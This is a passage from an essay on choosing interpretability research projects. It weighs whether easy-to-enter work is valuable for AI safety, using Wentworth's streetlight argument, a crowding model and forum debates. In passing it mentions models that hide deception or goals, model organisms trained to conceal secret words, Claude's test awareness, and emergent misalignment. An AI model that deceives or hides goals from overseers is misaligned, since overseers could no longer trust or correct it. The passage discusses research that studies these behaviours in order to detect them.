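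Defenders of more fundamental research worry most about those slower discoveries. A commenter on the announcement from Nanda's team argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to pay off within ten years. The team concedes that the biggest breakthroughs may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. But they think too many interpretability researchers choose such work because they enjoy it.

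Complete understanding could also matter for safety. In the 2025 interview, Wiblin raised the possibility that researchers could understand 90% of a model and miss deception hidden in the other 10%. A probe can't help if nobody knows what to train it to find. Nanda agreed that partial understanding can't provide certainty, but he doesn't expect any other method to do so either. He would rather combine several imperfect safeguards, and he thinks catching deceptive models with even medium reliability would be very valuable.

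Tiny models are the natural place to start for anyone who wants complete explanations, because checking every part is at least possible. Progress there has been slow. AlgZoo, announced in January 2026, is a collection of models that researchers had not yet interpreted, though each has fewer than 1,500 parameters. GPT-2 Small has more than 80,000 times as many. Someone who believes in full reverse-engineering can reasonably treat AlgZoo as the right next problem, but the small size of its models suggests that the approach is far from explaining a model like Claude. Researchers have already applied probes and steering vectors to models of that scale, though these methods rest on much less understanding of the model.

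## Whether ease of entry is evidence of safety value

Probes and steering vectors are among the easiest interpretability techniques to learn, and AI companies have found them the most useful. This could be a coincidence, or it could mean that easy work tends to be valuable. Several critics of the field think that easy work tends to be worthless, and they would presumably call probes an exception.

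Bayes' rule shows what these people disagree about. Suppose a newcomer knows nothing about a research area except that it is easy to enter, and wants to know whether work in it makes advanced AI safer:

$$\frac{P(\text{valuable} \mid \text{easy})}{P(\text{not valuable} \mid \text{easy})} = \frac{P(\text{valuable})}{P(\text{not valuable})} \times \frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{valuable})}{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{not valuable})}$$

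Ease of entry is a good sign if valuable areas are easy to enter more often than worthless ones are. It is a bad sign if they are easy to enter less often, and it is not evidence either way if the rates are equal. Nobody has the data to compare these rates, so people argue about them indirectly.

### Short feedback loops

An hour spent on an important problem achieves nothing if the researcher can't make any progress on it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by a Google DeepMind team, argues that research with feedback loops makes more progress for the same effort than research without them. The team thinks long-term progress usually breaks down into shorter steps, so researchers who can check each step will notice mistakes sooner. The team would make the same argument even if human-level AI were still 20 years away.

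In one of the team's examples, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin wanted to know what a language model learns from reasoning training. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared, token by token, that model's predictions with those of its base model (the version without reasoning training). The predictions mostly agreed, and differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself.

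The researchers then had the base model continue from "Wait", and it was decent at correcting itself. Perhaps it already had the skill but wasn't using it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to choose when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Each experiment gave them the idea for the next. Working this way would have been much harder if every result had taken a month.

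But a project's speed is only half of what determines its value for safety:

$$\text{safety progress per hour} = \text{results per hour} \times \text{safety progress per result}$$

Suppose one student gets 20 results a week, each with a 1% chance of mattering for safety, and another gets one result a week with a 30% chance. With these invented numbers, the slower student expects 0.3 useful results a week and the faster one 0.2. A short feedback loop increases the number of results, but it makes each result more useful only if the feedback is about safety or something closely connected to it.

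The team's own work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had a clear number to improve, but the researchers could learn little from that number about whether SAEs could do what they had hoped. So the argument from feedback loops is a reason to choose, among projects that already aim at a safety goal, those where progress towards it can be checked quickly, but not a reason to favour easy work in general.

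Nanda describes a similar order of priorities in his talk on the team's change of direction. The team first looks for problems that matter for advanced AI going well, then narrows them to those that suit interpretability researchers, and then to those it can study on today's models. Only the last filter is about ease. A newcomer who starts from a tutorial or a free set of SAEs applies that filter first and may never apply the other two.

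Work can also be easy to evaluate, which is different from being easy to start. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka, includes the suggestion that Nanda and his fellows should prioritise immediately useful projects, partly because a field is healthier when people can evaluate its work in simple ways. Ease of evaluation is better evidence of value than cheap hardware is. A company can count how many harmful requests a probe catches and compare it with a language model doing the same job, so it will soon drop a useless probe. Studying a circuit in GPT-2 Small takes equally cheap hardware, but no comparable test shows whether finding the circuit made anything safer.

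### The streetlight argument

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers work on problems because those problems are easy, and that few work on the problems most likely to decide whether humanity survives. He compares the field to the old joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

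He explains this with two imaginary newcomers who join a programme like MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge which is right. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves for technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him.

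Over time, the field fills up with people like Bob. Funders can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether his work will help. Bob doesn't work on interpretability in this story, but an interpretability student who gets a new plot every few minutes is in much the same position.

Wentworth also invents a new researcher, Carol, who begins to think about sensor tampering and wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors at all. She sees no way to start and returns to something easier within seconds. Afterwards, she justifies the switch by telling herself that the easier version may make useful marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems may solve the harder one. Most often, according to Wentworth, people in her position don't think about it, because their friends treat the work as useful.

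Other researchers have applied the argument directly to interpretability. In a forum debate about the field's popularity, one researcher attributed it to well-scoped projects, quick feedback and a feeling of progress. The researcher thought most directions that could help align much more capable systems offer none of these and are miserable to work on.

Wentworth uses the story of Alice and Bob to make a good case that the field would fill up with easy work whether or not that work was valuable. He notes that, on his model, the easy work could still turn out to be the right work. The story is therefore a reason to ignore how many people work on interpretability, but not a reason to think the work is worthless. To conclude that, we would also need to know that what the field needs lies outside the easy work. Wentworth says he isn't trying to convince anyone of that in this essay, and he refers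 readers elsewhere for the arguments.

Carol's story has a different weakness. In it, almost any defence of an easier problem counts as a rationalisation, even one that may be true. "The easier version will make useful marginal progress" is close to how Nanda's team defends its proxy tasks. People do flinch from hard problems, and it is worth asking a student whether they have, but a reason they thought of after flinching can still be a good one.

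A better argument for treating ease as a bad sign is that if a problem is both easy and important, somebody has probably already solved it. The easy problems that remain would therefore tend to be less important.

This reasoning applies best to topics that have been easy to study for a long time. Researchers have had years to look for circuits in GPT-2 Small, so a student should be suspicious of an important question about it that would take only a weekend to answer. The reasoning applies much less to new behaviour. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was simple and mattered to a real safety assessment, and nobody had done it earlier because models had hardly shown that kind of test awareness before 2025. The Google DeepMind team wrote that December that it was much easier to have a massive impact in the interpretability of reasoning models than in SAEs, because fewer people had explored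 reasoning models.

Critics who worry about the streetlight effect also disagree about whether it applies to interpretability. The commenter who invoked Newton and Darwin against the team's plan complained that much of the safety field had given up on solving alignment in a principled way. Yet the same commenter considered mechanistic interpretability one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good, the other being agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason. In another forum discussion, a theorist took nearly the opposite view, arguing that language models aren't minds and that studying them therefore avoids the hard part. Given this disagreement, a newcomer can't learn much from the streetlight metaphor alone.

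Wentworth's proposed remedy requires people with years of training. He thinks they need roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to make progress on the core problems, and after trying to train people himself, he concluded that nothing replaces years of study. Five years at 2,000 hours a year is 10,000 hours, 50 times as long as Nanda allows for learning the basics of interpretability. Wentworth would mostly recruit people who have already put in those years, so the field would have far less training to do, but it would have no quick way in to offer a 20-year-old student who wants to help now.

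### What happens when an easy field fills up

A field that is easy to enter attracts people, and as it grows, each new project may add less than the one before. Wiblin said when introducing Nanda on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that interpretability had grown from probably a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two research areas are equally valuable. In each, the first finished project is worth 100 points, the second 50, and the $n$th $100/n$. A newcomer needs 200 hours to learn the basics and finish a project in the area that is easier to enter, and 2,000 hours in the other.

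Now suppose 700 newcomers arrive. Six hundred can spare more than 200 hours but less than 2,000, so they can finish something only in the area that is easier to enter. The other 100 have time for either area and split evenly, since they know the two are equally valuable. The easier area ends up with 650 people and the harder one with 50.

A funder who can pay for another 2,000 hours has to choose between ten more newcomers in the cheap area and one in the expensive area. The better choice depends on how many people are already there:

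| People in the cheap area | People in the expensive area | Value of ten more cheap projects | Value of one more expensive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 293 | 100 |
| 500 | 50 | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 650 | 50 | 1.53 | 1.96 |

When nobody is working in either area, the one that is easier to enter gives the funder nearly three times as much value for the same hours. That advantage is gone once 500 people have joined that area, and at 650 the project in the harder-to-enter area is worth about 28% more. The quality of the work in the easier-to-enter area hasn't dropped, but other people have already done the most valuable parts.

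The result depends heavily on how fast the value falls. If the $n$th project is worth $100/n^s$, the cheap area remains the better choice for as long as

$$\left(\frac{n_{\text{cheap}}}{n_{\text{expensive}}}\right)^{s} < \frac{\text{cost of an expensive project}}{\text{cost of a cheap project}}$$

The table uses $s = 1$, so ten projects in the easier area and one in the harder area are worth the same when the easier area has ten times as many people. With $s = 0.5$, it takes 100 times as many. With 650 people in the easier area, the ten projects would then be worth about 39 points, against 14 for the harder one. Nobody has measured how fast the value of interpretability projects falls as more people join, so we can't tell from the size of the field alone whether it has too many people.

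The value of a project may rise at first as the field grows. The people who built TransformerLens and wrote the tutorials made everyone else's projects easier, and a new result about GPT-2 Small is more useful when there are other results to compare it with.

Crowding is also easier to judge for a topic than for the whole field. By 2025, work on small improvements to SAEs had become crowded, but research on reasoning models had not. Nanda's team finds it hard to tell whether too many people work on ambitious reverse-engineering, though it thinks the next interpretability researcher would probably do more good elsewhere. Some organisers have acted on similar judgements. MATS, for example, deliberately reduced interpretability's share of its research in early 2025.

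A crowded topic is still suitable for practice, though crowding matters once a student wants to contribute something new. A student who reproduces the analysis of a known circuit learns as much as the first student to reproduce it, and probably more, because there are more write-ups to check against.

### What popularity can tell a newcomer

In the example, the area that is easier to teach has 13 times as many people as the harder one, although the two are equally valuable. A newcomer who judged the areas by their size would wrongly conclude that the easier one was far more valuable.

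If projects in the area that is easier to enter were worth only a tenth as much as those in the harder one, the 600 people with limited time would still join it, because they can't finish a project anywhere else. The 100 with a choice would go to the harder area, at least at first. The easier area would therefore still have six times as many people, despite being much less valuable. If its projects were instead worth ten times as much, all 700 would join it.

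So the total is weak evidence of value, while the choices of people who could work on either are quite informative. In interpretability, the people with that choice are mostly experienced researchers. Many of them still work with models' internals, which counts in the field's favour. But the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards problems more directly connected to safety, and away from the tiny models that beginners start on. Nanda told Wiblin that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being "an incredibly big deal" and now sees a high chance of it being "a medium big deal".

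Even these choices are imperfect evidence. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability is better at it than at anything else, so they may sensibly stay even if a newcomer with the same beliefs would choose another field. People also become attached to their own subject.

People debating the field's popularity on a forum suggested several further causes unrelated to safety. The first poster argued that interpretability grows faster than other safety work because it can also make AI more capable, which companies want. One commenter pointed out that interpretability experience helps people get well-paid jobs in ordinary machine learning, which makes trying it less risky. Another said that academics find interpretability easier to understand and less strange than most alignment research.

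Two participants questioned the commercial explanation. One was sceptical that Google DeepMind supports Nanda's MATS stream to recruit people for capabilities work, and the other didn't think interpretability had yet made any major difference to capabilities. But even if the commercial explanation were false, the field would still attract newcomers for the other reasons, whether or not their work made AI safer.

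### Replies from the forum debates

A second debate took place in the comments on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a post that disputes most of the ways people expect interpretability to reduce risks from AI. One participant accepted that past work had helped people understand deep learning. But because safety research was short of money, the participant argued, the question was how much one more hour of interpretability would achieve compared with an hour of something else.

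Another participant replied that research effort isn't interchangeable between subjects. Interpretability has quick feedback and established methods, and it suits people with a machine learning background. Someone who never feels progress, or isn't sure what problem they are solving, is unlikely to do good work on a more important subject. On this view, the scarcest resource may be people excited enough about a problem to work on it well, and more funding can't easily supply them.

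Both positions have merit because they concern different resources. In the invented example, the 600 people with limited time can't switch to the area that is harder to enter, so the hours they spend in the easier area take nothing away from the harder one. Money and supervisors' time can be moved between areas. Nanda, for example, could have spent his 18 hours of meetings with each pair of fellows on people working on something else. A beginner's interpretability project therefore takes little away from other safety research until somebody pays for it or supervises it.

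The participant who defended interpretability wanted people to find problems that matter and make them easier to get excited about, rather than choose problems because they are easy. In another discussion, someone used the streetlight joke to make this point, saying that no topic is under a streetlight until somebody builds one there.

Students can already practise finding hidden knowledge in the secret-word models of Cywiński and colleagues, and hidden goals in other model organisms.

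An experienced researcher may need months to build a problem that a beginner can attempt in a weekend. The problem may also differ from the ones that matter for safety. A model trained to hide a word may not resemble one that hides its intentions to serve its own goals, and a method that finds the word may be useless on the second model.

A third participant in the debate questioned the choice between interpretability and conceptual work, which tries to clarify the problem of alignment itself. They expected the best conceptual research to happen alongside experiments, and thought that work with neither experiments nor proofs was almost always doomed. The main exception they could think of was threat modelling, which means working out how AI might cause a catastrophe. They asked for counterexamples and later noted getting many downvotes and no examples. A lack of examples in a comment thread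 is weak evidence, but if they are right, learning to run experiments is useful preparation even for someone who wants to work on the harder questions.

People can also leave mechanistic interpretability. Daniel Tan says he moved on because the most advanced AI systems now combine a model with tools, other models and a lot of surrounding software, while interpretability researchers mostly study one transformer at a time. He found the timing frustrating because practical demonstrations of interpretability were just starting to appear. As a MATS fellow, he co-wrote the original study of emergent misalignment, which trained models to write insecure code and then questioned them about unrelated subjects. The central result required no hooks into the models' activations, and interpretability researchers have since spent much time trying to explain it.

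Nanda's team thinks the skills carry over well. To design a patching experiment or choose a small edit to a prompt, a researcher has to think of other explanations and rule them out. Wiblin reports that seven of the 50 junior researchers Nanda had mentored by 2025 were working at major AI companies. That figure doesn't show how many stayed in interpretability or whether their work made anything safer.

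Bob's story is the reason for caution here. People could leave an easy field at any time, but they have no particular reason to while they keep getting small results. Nanda advises dropping a project after each sprint unless it is going very well. This helps, but a student can follow that advice for years and still choose every new project from the same field.

### Questions for a supervisor

For a throwaway practice project, it is enough to ask whether the student will learn something and finish on time. A project meant to help with safety calls for harder questions, some from the Google DeepMind team's advice and the rest from the arguments above.

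1. If the project succeeded completely, what would anyone do differently with a more capable model? "Train a probe for this and test it on real traffic" is a good answer. If the student can only say that we would understand GPT-2 Small better, the project may still be good practice.

2. Why has nobody done it already? The best answer is that the model, tool or behaviour is new. If the project has been easy for three years, either someone has done it and the student should search again, or people looked at it and decided it wasn't worth a weekend.

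3. Would the student still choose it if it took ten times as long? Nobody has to do the slower version. But if the student immediately loses interest, ease was probably the main attraction, and it is worth spending an hour looking for a question that is nearly as easy and matters more.

4. Does it need a model's internals? If changing the prompt answers the question, the student has saved a week and can move on to a harder one.

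5. Will the student learn something about a method or about this particular model? The team thinks most facts about models that are far from future systems aren't directly useful for safety, and that such projects mainly show which methods work. A project on a small model should therefore usually compare its method with a simpler one, so that someone with a larger model knows which to try.

6. When will the student stop? The team suggests fixing a date in advance and discussing the results on that date with somebody outside the project. If the student wants more time and still has no way to test the idea, the supervisor can agree to one extension with its own deadline, and should refuse a second.
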